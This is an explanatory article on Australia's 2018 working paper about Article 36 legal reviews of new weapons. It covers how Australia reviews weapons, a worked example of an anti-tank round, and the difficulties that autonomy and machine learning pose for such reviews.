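# Australia's 2018 working paper on legal reviews of autonomous weapons

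## The duty to review new weapons and the 2018 meeting

Australia submitted the working paper "The Australian Article 36 Review Process" to a United Nations expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in August 2018. The paper describes how Australia checks a new weapon against international law before its armed forces may use it, and presents such national checks as a safeguard on autonomy in weapons.

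An autonomous weapon system is roughly a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. States disagree about the exact definition and about whether such weapons require new law. Some governments want a treaty to ban or restrict them. Australia pointed instead to the duty to review new weapons, which most states already have under a 1977 treaty.

### What Article 36 requires

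The duty is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, including the choice of weapons and targets. Its best-known treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. In 1977 states supplemented them with Additional Protocol I, which covers the conduct of hostilities and the protection of civilians and now has 175 parties. Australia ratified the protocol in June 1991 and has been bound by it since December of that year.

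Article 36 of the protocol applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" violate the protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. Lawyers call this assessment a weapons review, or an Article 36 review. The full wording appears in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions and advises states on them.

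The four stages cover states that study and develop their own weapons as well as states that acquire them, so a government that buys a finished missile from abroad must still check it against its own legal obligations. The ICRC recommends a review at the earliest possible stage, and in any case before anyone uses the weapon. An early finding can halt a project or change a design, while a late one may leave only limits on use. Sanders and Copeland (2020) observe in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that some states nevertheless carry out one review near the end of the purchase. Sanders and Copeland consider this suitable for traditional weapons.

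The phrase "weapon, means or method" is broad. A means of warfare is the equipment forces fight with, and a method is how they use it. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the ICRC's handbook, includes weapons of every type, including those sold as "non-lethal", and the doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement that go with them. It cites Australia's defence instruction of June 2005, which counted targeting devices as weapons.

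The scope of the duty is less clear in borderline cases, because the protocol does not define its key terms. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, treats equipment as a means of warfare if it directly affects a force's offensive capability, even if it is not itself a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland took a similar position in 2017, saying that the review of a missile system should cover a targeting sensor that forms part of it. Buchan defines a method as a general way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing or attack by swarms of drones, and not the technique of a particular unit on a particular day.

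On Lawand's reading, a weapon is new to a state that acquires it for the first time, even if it is a decades-old rifle. A weapon also needs another review when a modification alters its function, or when the state joins a treaty that may affect its legality. Buchan would require a fresh review only after a material change, such as converting software that passively defends a state's own networks into software that pursues an attacker onto the attacker's networks. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not require one. The Australian Department of Defence similarly requires a legal review of a "new or materially modified" weapon before it enters service.

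The words "in some or all circumstances" are important in the article because most weapons are lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Only a few, such as poison, are unlawful wherever they are used. A bomb with a very wide destructive radius may be acceptable against an isolated base but very hard to use lawfully against a target in a crowded town. Lawand advises that in such a case the reviewing authority should attach conditions to its approval, and the armed forces should write those conditions into their rules of engagement or operating procedures.

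A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. This limit is sensible, but it gives great weight to the state's own description of the weapon's purpose, because the same design can pass review for one purpose and fail for another.

Lawand sets out the order in which a reviewer applies the law. The reviewer first checks for bans and restrictions on particular weapons, in treaties or in customary law (the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they are legally bound). Results can differ between countries, since a party to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines must reject a mine that a state outside the treaty might approve. If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules, which forbid weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, weapons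 that forces cannot direct at a specific military target, and weapons likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. If neither treaties nor customary law cover the weapon, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still apply.

Compliance with some of the general rules is hard to assess in advance. Proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, depends on what is near the target at the time, and commanders normally judge it in the field. A reviewer assessing a weapon before it is used in battle can ask only whether forces could use it lawfully in reasonably foreseeable situations.

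### What it leaves open

Article 36 prescribes no review procedure, so a state may set up a standing committee, convene one for each case or leave the task to a single official. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, as Lawand quotes it, the article implies a duty to establish some internal procedure, and other parties can ask to be informed about that procedure only. The article does not oblige a state to publish its findings or to reveal that it has reviewed a given weapon.

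States generally conduct reviews in secret and classify the results for national security reasons, which Buchan accepts as legitimate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a thorough review from a perfunctory one, and some doubt that certain states carry out reviews at all. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct them. A few others may do so in secret, but the gap between 20 and 175 is too large for secrecy to explain.

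No outside body checks the reviews either. The Australian Human Rights Commission criticised this in *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), saying that the process is internal and relies on good faith, and that nobody has the power to hold a state to its Article 36 duty.

### States outside the protocol

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. Like Sweden, it has reviewed weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. According to Buchan, the United States does so as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even without ratification. Israel, also outside the protocol, has called legal reviews the best instrument for keeping to lawful weapons but has not called them a general obligation.

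Whether customary law imposes the duty on states outside the protocol is contested. Supporters point to the protocol's many parties and to an early precedent, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, whose signatories renounced small explosive projectiles and reserved the right to reach further understandings as science improved armaments. Buchan sees two weaknesses in this argument. Most parties to the protocol probably do not carry out reviews, so their membership is poor evidence of practice. The practice of states outside the protocol should also carry particular weight, but the only two known to review weapons do not accept that Article 36 binds them as custom.

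Lawand avoids the problem with another argument. Every state is forbidden to use illegal weapons, she reasons, so a state that takes its obligations seriously has to find out which weapons are illegal. The ICRC has since tied the duty to Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for the law. This argument is persuasive, but it supports a narrower duty than Article 36 does. Buchan, who accepts it, notes that it requires a review only before a weapon is fielded, and only against international humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 requires review from the study stage and against every rule of international law that binds the state. Sanders and Copeland reach much the same conclusion. They find the trigger less clear for states outside the protocol, though practicality suggests a review before use in armed conflict.

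The United States, Israel, India and Turkey took part in the 2018 talks in Geneva but were not parties to Additional Protocol I.

### The Convention and the Group

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through added protocols. Its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Because states can add a protocol without reopening the rest, the CCW was a natural place to raise a new kind of weapon. In 2001, as Lawand records, its parties had already urged all states that did not yet conduct reviews of the Article 36 kind to begin.

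CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014. At the end of 2016 they agreed to create a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the Group), which first met in November 2017. Despite the name, its members are state delegations, many led by diplomats. The ICRC, campaigners and academics attend and may speak.

The Group cannot make law. It reports to the meeting of CCW parties, and its mandate required it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). In practice, one determined government can keep a recommendation out of the report. Under this rule, a proposal to share information about existing duties is easier to adopt than a proposal for a new treaty.

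For 2018 the Group had ten days, divided between 9–13 April and 27–31 August, with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill in the chair. More than 82 countries sent representatives to the August session, by the count of Surber (2018), in *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts*. Four substantive items stood on the agenda:

- 6(a), the characterisation of the weapons under discussion, since no definition had general support;
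- 6(b), the human element in the use of lethal force, and how people and machines interact in developing and using these weapons;
- 6(c), the potential military applications of the technology;
- 6(d), the possible options for dealing with the humanitarian and security challenges.

Weapons reviews fell under more than one item on this list. Some delegations counted the review as one of the points at which people exercise control over a weapon, which placed it under 6(b). Better reviews were also one of the policy options under 6(d), along with a proposal from Austria, Brazil and Chile to negotiate a binding treaty.

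### Australia's path to the paper

In its opening statement at the Group's first meeting, Australia (2017) called a sweeping prohibition of autonomous weapons "premature", but acknowledged the risks that cheap systems could spread to armed groups and that civilian technology could easily be put to military use. It described the Article 36 framework as particularly important for keeping such weapons within the law, and asked for more discussion of reviews. It also conceded that reviews would become more complex as artificial intelligence and machine learning developed. Australia did not explain how reviewers should deal with that, but said it remained committed to the existing framework.

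Little public information was available to inform discussion of reviews. By April 2016 six states had given short outlines of their procedures in the autonomous weapons talks, according to a briefing by Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit organisation named after the provision. The fullest comparison came in December 2017 from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) used answers to a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six others in Europe (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland). Australia was not included, although it had given the ICRC its 2005 instruction years before.

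At the April 2018 session, Argentina submitted a paper on strengthening review mechanisms. Australia's statement was more general. Australia (2018) hoped for a common understanding of the characteristics of these weapons and welcomed discussion of how advances in weapons technology would comply with international humanitarian law, increase precision and help commanders meet their obligations. The working paper followed in August and described the Australian review step by step.

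The Australian paper has two document symbols. It first circulated as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.6, the sixth paper of the August session, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* still lists an unformatted advance version under that number. The final report, dated 23 October 2018, combined the papers from both sessions into one series. The seven papers from April came first, so the Australian paper became CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.13. The similar symbol CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.6 refers to a Russian paper on definitions.

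The date in the online library of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, can also mislead. The library shows 8 April 2018, the day before the April session opened, beside the Australian paper and the other working papers of both sessions. The final report lists the paper among the documents of the 27–31 August session.

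## How Australia reviews a weapon

Australia used the working paper to explain its review process to the other delegations. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) cites it for the point that Defence Legal, the legal branch of the Australian Department of Defence, is responsible for the whole Article 36 process, including AI in new weapons. On this account, the same lawyers review autonomous weapons and conventional ones such as rifles. Copeland reviewed weapons for the department for more than 15 years, according to Australian Defence Magazine.

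The rules that bind Defence are in defence instructions, not the working paper. The department's civilian secretary and the chief of the defence force issue these instructions jointly under the Defence Act 1903. An instruction of June 2005 introduced the formal review, and later texts date from July 2020 and July 2023, both after the 2018 working paper.

### What starts a review

Additional Protocol I has required Australia to review new weapons since 1991, but Australian military lawyers were still drafting an instruction on these reviews in 2001, according to Massingham's doctoral thesis on Australia and weapons law, *The obligation to respect and to ensure respect in all circumstances* (2016). The finished instruction covered every weapon that the armed forces developed, acquired, adapted or modified after 1 June 2005. It did not apply retroactively to weapons already in service. Massingham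 cites two military lawyers, Blake and Imburgia, for the view that such weapons are presumed lawful until someone shows otherwise.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction* (2023) requires staff to involve Defence Legal in the study, development, adoption or acquisition of any new or materially modified weapon, means or method of warfare. They must do so at every formal decision gate, where a project needs approval to continue. The instruction also requires a legal review before the weapon enters service.

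For military personnel these duties are orders, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action. Civil servants risk sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal, and contracts bind contractors to the same duties. Australia can therefore enforce reviews internally, although no outside body can.

In practice, reviews seem to happen later than the instruction intends. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a case study of an Australian autonomous system, found that they typically come late in the acquisition process, which leaves little room to change the design in response. The researchers were proposing a method that starts earlier, so they had reason to stress the problem. But Australia's own 2019 paper on the System of Control, as summarised in *Meaningful human command* (2023), also suggests that reviews come late, since it places Article 36 reviews in the stage that runs from testing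 to acceptance.

Copeland's Lawful by Design initiative aims to get legal questions raised earlier. It helps companies treat the law as a design requirement, and it urges purchasing agencies to demand evidence of legal compliance when companies tender for a contract. At that stage Defence has not yet committed to a product, so a legal objection is much less expensive to resolve.

### Who conducts it

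The 2005 instruction gave the task to the Director-General of the Australian Defence Force Legal Service. Under the current rules, the department's Chief Counsel controls all legal advice in Defence. Lawyers who give it need the Chief Counsel's written approval and normally a practising certificate from an Australian state or territory. The Chief Counsel can also approve outside lawyers.

The instruction forbids staff to interfere with the independence of this advice, including by improperly trying to influence its outcome. This matters because the lawyers work for the department seeking the weapon. The rule guards against pressure in individual reviews, but it does not make the reviewers independent of Defence.

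Other countries have organised reviews differently. Sweden, for example, uses a delegation of legal, military, medical and technical experts, which meets three or four times a year and decides by consensus. The Australian instructions put lawyers in charge and leave them to obtain technical help. In January 2016 Defence told Massingham that it was considering whether wider use of legal and other specialists would improve its reviews. According to the United Nations report, speakers in the Group's discussion in Geneva in August 2018 also stressed that lawyers should not conduct reviews alone.

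### What the reviewers receive

Attached to the 2005 instruction was a form for the legal review. Besides details identifying the weapon, it covered:

- the intended use of the weapon;
- its intended effect on equipment and people;
- the reason for acquiring it;
- the injuries that normal use is likely to cause;
- other weapons that could serve the same purpose;
- other armed forces or agencies, in Australia or abroad, that have the weapon or are considering it;
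- any evaluation available from those forces or agencies.

Several of these entries provide facts for specific legal tests. For example, a reviewer needs to know the likely injuries and the alternatives to judge whether suffering is unnecessary. Australia can use foreign evaluations to avoid some testing, but another state's legal conclusion may rest on different treaties.

None of the seven entries concerns sensors, software or how a weapon identifies a target. This hardly matters for a rifle, since the soldier identifies the target, but it is the information a lawyer would need most when reviewing an autonomous weapon. Defence told Massingham that the process in use by 2016 was more comprehensive than the one in the instruction, so reviewers may well have asked for more than the form required.

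### The legal tests

The Australian Department of Defence released its *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) under freedom of information law, together with papers that outline the Australian tests. These papers include what seems to be the department's guide to reviewing new weapons, with headings for the general tests and a list of treaties.

The list names 18 treaties and declarations, from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, and ends with an entry for every other treaty or customary rule that binds Australia. Some of these agreements ban a type of weapon, such as expanding bullets, biological weapons, chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and lasers designed to blind. Others restrict where or how states may act. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for instance, would matter for a weapon placed in orbit.

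If no specific ban applies, reviewers apply the general tests. The first concerns unnecessary suffering, under Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I. The International Court of Justice described this in 1996 as harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives. The test compares the harm with what the military objective requires, so a terrible injury does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. Fragments that X-rays cannot detect clearly fail the test, since they make wounds harder to treat without adding to the weapon's military value.

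Article 51(4) sets out the two-part test for indiscriminate effects. A weapon fails the first part if forces cannot direct it at a specific military target, such as a long-range rocket so inaccurate that it could land anywhere in a city. It fails the second if they cannot keep its effects within the limits the protocol sets. A contagious biological agent could reach the right military base and still fail, because the infection would spread beyond the base.

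The Australian headings also refer to proportionality, which commanders normally judge in the field, and to the duty to choose means and methods of attack that minimise harm to civilians. Sanders and Copeland point out that in a traditional review, the lawyer presumes that the human operator will comply with the law. That is reasonable when a trained soldier aims the weapon, but less of the task depends on the operator when the weapon selects the target.

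Another heading covers environmental harm. The threshold of widespread, long-term and severe damage comes from Articles 35(3) and 55 of the protocol, which cover both intended and expected damage. Damage must meet all three conditions, so few conventional weapons are likely to fail the test. The treaty list also includes the 1976 convention on environmental modification. Under that convention, widespread, long-lasting or severe effects are each enough, but it covers only the deliberate manipulation of natural processes as a weapon.

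Massingham's general account of weapons reviews adds the Martens clause, which refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the clause still applies, and called it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. The clause is hard to use as a test because lawyers disagree about what it forbids on its own. Massingham also cites William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, who advises reviewers to consider likely developments in the law. A weapon that is lawful when a government orders it may be banned before its service life ends.

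### The result and who acts on it

A review can end in approval, approval with conditions or a finding that the weapon is unlawful. The result does not bind other states. The negotiators of the protocol considered a committee of states to assess new weapons, but the proposal fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed, so each government reaches its own conclusion.

Within Defence, the review takes the form of legal advice. The 2023 instruction requires a review before a weapon enters service but does not specify what happens after an adverse finding. It leaves legal risks to the officials with authority to manage them and requires those officials to keep the Chief Counsel informed, which suggests that they, rather than the lawyers, make the decision. A finding of illegality should carry great weight, because an official who ignored it could put Australia in breach of its treaty obligations,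 but the text does not make it a formal veto.

Australia's 2006 manual on the law of armed conflict makes commanders at all levels responsible for their forces' compliance, but a commander can observe a condition on a weapon's use only if it appears in orders, training or procedures. Defence keeps a database of its reviews. In 2016 it was considering how to make the database easier to search and share review results more widely, which suggests that findings did not always reach the people who could use them.

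Modifying a weapon can trigger a new review. The 2005 instruction covered all modified weapons, whereas the later texts require a review only if the modification is material. Under the narrower wording, lawyers need not review trivial changes, but someone must first decide whether a change is material. The Group adopted a similar threshold in its 2018 report, which calls for review of modifications that significantly change the use of an existing weapon.

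### Changes since 2018

Australia's written rules have changed since it submitted the working paper. In July 2020 the Department of Defence cancelled a separate provision called "Legal review of new weapons" and moved the subject into a broader provision on legal services. The new text expressly covers means and methods of warfare. Massingham had found that the 2005 instruction appeared to cover only weapons, in which case a new way of using an existing weapon would not have required review. The 2023 edition repeats the 2020 wording on weapons.

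Some of the rules in the 2020 text may describe what reviewers were already doing in 2018. Defence told Massingham in January 2016 that the old instruction no longer reflected how reviewers worked. It was already considering involving lawyers earlier and finding a better way to review means and methods, and both changes appear in the 2020 text.

In March 2026 Defence published a policy on the responsible use of AI, according to Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026). The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) reports that the policy commits Defence to Article 36 reviews of AI in weapon systems. This commitment largely restates a duty Australia already had. The policy gives little detail on testing, and The Conversation's article likens it to a statement of intent. Reviewers still need to know what test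 results would justify approving a weapon that relies on AI.

### An artillery round as an example

An anti-tank artillery system presented to the Group in 2018 shows how these steps fit together. Its warhead contains two munitions, each of which can fire a metal slug. The human operator selects only the target area. Each munition then scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. It attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can control or abort the attack once the munitions are released. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

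This example can illustrate the Australian process, although the example is not Australia's own. Suppose Australia wanted to buy the round. The weapon would be new to Australia, so the project staff would have to involve Defence Legal from the first decision gate. The staff would describe the intended use as stopping armoured vehicles, list the likely injuries to a vehicle's crew, and name guided missiles and ordinary shells as alternatives. They could also ask the two states for their evaluations. The Group's report records the two approvals but not the reasoning behind them, and Australia would have to reach its own conclusion in any case.

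The treaty check would depend on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Australia joined in 2012. The convention generally bans shells that release explosive submunitions, but it exempts a shell that meets five conditions. The shell must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The round has two submunitions, and they destroy themselves if they find no target. The reviewer would still need the manufacturer's data on their weight and electronics. If they weighed three kilograms each, Australia would have to refuse the round, while a state outside the convention could buy it.

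The round would probably pass the rule against unnecessary suffering. The slug is designed to pierce armour, and the round would fail only if its effects on a crew were worse than those of other anti-tank weapons, without a matching military benefit. It is also implausible that a weapon of this size would cause environmental damage on the scale that the protocol forbids.

The test for indiscriminate effects needs closer attention. A circle 200 metres across covers about 31,400 square metres, more than four football pitches, and the operator does not choose which object in that area the munition will strike. The munition can be directed at a specific military target only if its sensors can reliably distinguish a tank from other large, warm, metal objects. A reviewer would want results from trials with buses, tractors and burning wrecks in the search area, and the failure rate of the self-destruct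 mechanism.

Like an ordinary shell, the munition cannot be recalled once fired. But an ordinary shell falls where the crew aimed it, whereas this munition may strike a vehicle that entered the area after firing, so precautions must come before release. The presenter in Geneva argued that the round's precision gives it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. That is a good argument if the alternative is a barrage of high-explosive shells, but a weaker one if it is a guided missile that an operator can steer away at the last moment.

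The review could plausibly end in approval with conditions. Defence might allow the round only where recent surveillance shows no civilian vehicles that the sensors could mistake for tanks, and set a maximum delay between the last observation and firing. The artillery's operating procedures and training would have to include those limits. If the manufacturer later changed the software so that the munitions also attacked lighter vehicles, the modification would be material and the round would need a new review, because trials on tanks would provide little evidence that the munitions could distinguish an army truck from a civilian one.

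## Where autonomy strains the review

Nine months before it submitted the working paper, Australia argued that weapons reviews would stop the most worrying autonomous weapons. Its statement to the yearly meeting of CCW parties, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017), refers to "the logical impossibility of uncontrolled or unpredictable systems having military utility" or passing weapons reviews.

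Australia argued that armed forces would have no use for a weapon they cannot control or predict, and that reviewers would reject one. It presumably meant that existing procedures already keep such weapons out of service, though it did not say so. That conclusion follows only if reviewers can recognise an unpredictable system in advance, and if a system they find predictable stays predictable in use.

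### Testing Australia's argument

The premise that armed forces have no use for weapons they cannot control is true in extreme cases, since no commander wants a weapon that may attack friendly troops. But armed forces already use weapons that nobody can control after release, such as anti-tank rounds that search for their own targets. Australia must have meant weapons over which nobody exercises control at any point, even by choosing the area and time of the attack, and few proposed weapons fit that description.

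A useful ability to adapt may also bring some unpredictability. According to Acheson's *A simple premise* (2018), a lieutenant colonel from the US Military Academy told the Group in August 2018 that autonomous weapons are meant to help forces adapt to uncertain environments. Acheson, who campaigns for a ban, disagreed. But a machine that adapts to events will do things its designers did not individually specify, and an army may want it for that reason.

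According to the United Nations report, Gautam Shroff, chief scientist of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, described a different problem at the same session. He said that deep learning systems, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, can be highly accurate and still make glaring errors with great confidence. Such a system could be right often enough to be worth buying and still occasionally attack a civilian vehicle for a reason nobody foresaw, so "logical impossibility" is too strong a term.

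The premise about reviews is true of a weapon that behaves almost at random, because forces could not direct it at a specific military target. But Article 36 sets no minimum level of predictability. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said at a Geneva side event in April 2018 that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons. Reviewers must therefore decide how much unpredictability is too much. If "unpredictable" means "too unpredictable to be lawful", the premise is true by definition and does not help them decide.

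A new treaty would not remove this difficulty, because if states banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, they would still need reviews to verify that a weapon was predictable. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, makes this point in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series*, published by a law institute at the US Military Academy.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that reviewers can recognise the problem in advance. Hagström explained that an autonomous system works within its "design space", the conditions its designers planned for, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. A weapon could therefore perform reliably in every trial and still behave erratically in conditions not covered by the trials.

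### Dörmann's four challenges

Knut Dörmann, the chief legal officer of the ICRC, gave the Group a more detailed account of the difficulties on 27 August 2018, the first day of the session for which Australia wrote its working paper. Dörmann welcomed the renewed interest in reviews and named four challenges:

- deciding when a system needs a review, including after changes to an existing system;
- choosing the criteria, which may include humanitarian law, particular treaties, the operating environment, the Martens clause and ethical considerations;
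- organising the assessment, since states have wide discretion and need enough expertise;
- dealing with uncertainty, which raises new questions of compliance and makes testing difficult.

According to Acheson's account, Dörmann argued that if a machine can start an attack itself, the location, timing and nature of that attack become uncertain. The legality of an attack depends on all three. The crew of an ordinary gun determines them when it fires, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not determine any of them exactly.

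### Software changes and learning

Unlike a rifle, an autonomous weapon can behave differently after a software update, with no change to its hardware. Australia requires a new review after a material modification, but it is hard to tell which updates are material. For example, an update that helps a system recognise tanks at night might also change how it classifies tractors in daylight.

Sanders and Copeland, both Australian Army legal officers, suggest handling changes to a weapon at two levels. An operational or field review could cover small changes and build on lawyers' work from before the weapon entered service. More significant changes, such as adding machine learning or improving the system's ability to reason about context, might need analysis at the strategic level of government. This would spare lawyers a full review after every update, but someone would still have to classify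 each change before its effects were clear. Repeating the earlier trials after every update would give better evidence of its effects than the size of the change does.

A change of setting can matter as much to a weapon's legal review as a change of software. Sanders and Copeland would extend the review to environments where the weapon must interpret data unlike the data used in its original assessment. A system that passed trials in open desert could need another assessment before use in a town, even if nobody had altered it.

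Learning systems are harder to review. In April 2018, delegations asked whether a system that teaches itself would need a new review every time it changed. The answer depends on when it learns. If learning stops before the weapon enters service, reviewers can test the finished version and treat any retrained version as a modification. A weapon that keeps learning in the field has no finished version, so its software may no longer match what reviewers approved.

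Sanders and Copeland reply that weapons that change how they operate need continuing legal review of those changes. This follows from the purpose of a review, but a system could change during a battle faster than lawyers could assess it. The audience at Hagström's event also discussed the impossibility of reviewing a weapon where it is operating.

In 2018, delegations to the Group mentioned the simpler solution of ruling out systems that can keep giving themselves new purposes without human input. A state could go further and switch off all learning before deployment, which would make the system somewhat less adaptable. This would solve the problem of repeated reviews, but the software could still respond unpredictably to unfamiliar data. The ICRC has said that machine learning in targeting would raise fundamental legal concerns to the extent that its functioning and outcomes are inherently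 unpredictable.

### Testing for different settings

Sanders and Copeland use the example of a drone to show how performance can depend on the setting. The drone might recognise a military target to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. They propose a table that records, for each legal rule, how well the system performs under different conditions, including light, obscured vision, distance and terrain. Engineers could use the same table to improve the design.

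With only five settings for each of those four conditions, such a table would have 625 combinations for a single task. By a common statistical rule, 300 trials without an error give 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Reaching that assurance separately for every combination would take 187,500 trials without an error.

No state could run that many live trials for each task, so much of the testing would have to be simulated. Sanders and Copeland cite a proposal by Copeland and Reynolds to review the code first, then run virtual tests and then physical ones. A weakness found early can lead to a better design or to a requirement that a person make the affected decision. But a simulation covers only the conditions its designers thought to include, and the weapon's design space has the same limit.

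Where performance falls short, the reviewer can restrict use. In the drone example, the review would recommend limits on attacks through smoke. This is practical and resembles the conditions reviewers already attach to conventional weapons. A group of researchers, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), has pointed out that such limits may reduce harmful effects but do not make the system more predictable. These limits also depend on the drone or its operator noticing when conditions change. If smoke drifts across the target area after launch, the drone must detect it and stop, or an operator must be able to intervene.

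### Judging an attack before it happens

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern each particular attack. Distinction requires forces to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, while precautions include checking the target and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An ordinary review largely leaves it to the commander or operator to apply these rules.

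Sanders and Copeland illustrate the change with a heavy machine gun. When a soldier fires it, the reviewer does not have to examine whether the user will spare an enemy who has surrendered. If the same gun is part of an autonomous system that defends itself, the reviewer must examine that question in detail, along with distinction and precautions. Copeland told Australian Defence Magazine that the legal risk of a conventional weapon typically comes from how it is operated, whereas AI makes legal risk inherent in the system.

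In Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Copeland proposes an extra step called a functional review. It concentrates on the software and covers only the functions that targeting rules govern. Reviewers identify the relevant rules, choose a standard of compliance and obtain performance data. They then assess the legal risk in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Finally, they decide how much human control the weapon needs and confirm who is responsible for it.

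Choosing a standard of compliance is difficult. For distinction, Sanders and Copeland refer to the *Galić* case, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used "reasonable belief" to decide whether a person or object was a lawful target. A machine has no beliefs, so a state would have to translate the test into a measurable level of performance. The state might, for ethical reasons, demand more of a machine than of a soldier. The law sets no figure, so two states could reach different conclusions from identical test results.

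Proportionality is harder to test because it requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage. The Australian Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary inquiry that AI arguably can never comply with the rule, since it cannot understand the intrinsic value of human life. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, which records this view, also records Liivoja's view that existing humanitarian law can in principle deal with new technologies but that many rules may need fresh interpretation.

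The Commission's objection is strong against a machine that does the weighing itself, but weaker if a person does the weighing and sets the limits within which the machine may act. Sanders, in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, describes controls at the programming or deployment stage that would prevent strikes when the relevant factors cannot be adequately assessed. For example, a commander might approve attacks on warships in a closed stretch of sea for one hour. The same approach would be much less convincing for a week-long patrol over a city, because the military value of a target and the number of civilians nearby could change many times after the commander's decision.

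The parliamentary subcommittee concluded that existing law, including Article 36, is adequate to regulate AI in weapons. It also said that Defence would need to develop test and evaluation frameworks to verify these systems before they enter service, so the law would work only once those frameworks existed.

### The System of Control

Australia presented a broader answer to the Group in March 2019, in a paper called "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Its central claim is that people control a weapon through many decisions over its lifetime, not just the decision to fire. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) quotes Australia's description of a system that "incrementally builds upon itself".

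Sanders counts nine stages in the system. The main layers run as follows:

- **Government direction.** Ministers set strategic priorities, and policy documents guide the armed forces on what to acquire and the broad settings in which to consider using it.
- **Design and testing.** Engineers build in limits, and testers check whether the weapon performs as intended.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers assess the weapon against Australia's obligations before it enters service.
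- **Training.** Users learn how to operate the weapon and what its limitations are.
- **Orders for use.** Rules of engagement and targeting directives state when and how forces may use it.
- **Evaluation after use.** The results feed back into all the other stages.

These layers also apply to a rifle. A government decides to buy it, testers and lawyers approve it, and the soldier who carries it has training and orders. Australia proposed recognising the same layers as human control over an autonomous weapon. Sanders explains that, on this view, a fully autonomous system could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if its design and the limits on its deployment were adequate.

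The system deals with the problem of particular attacks better than a review alone, because a lawyer's restriction can become a software limit, a training requirement and an order. If the review finds that a drone performs poorly in smoke, the targeting directive can forbid its use there. But each layer relies on the others. According to Acheson, Dörmann told the Group in 2018 that reviews must work to ensure human control but do not themselves constitute it. More layers before deployment do not fully answer that objection if no one can respond to what happens afterwards.

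Sanders broadly supports the approach but sees a risk in each of its strengths. It relies on procedures that armed forces already have, which makes it cheap and familiar, but officials could adopt the label without doing the extra work that autonomy requires. It also spreads responsibility across the stages of a weapon's life, so each person may assume that legal compliance is somebody else's job. In the Group's 2018 discussion, some delegations argued that distributing control does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every stage. This is true only if each stage has a named person with a defined duty.

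According to Sanders, participants from Australian government, academia and industry at a University of Queensland conference found the system a useful starting point, but said that it now had to specify the standards a machine must meet, how the different checks interact, and which legal decisions people may delegate. Defence told the parliamentary inquiry that its "system of controls" applies to all technologies, including autonomous weapons and AI.

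### Review throughout a weapon's life

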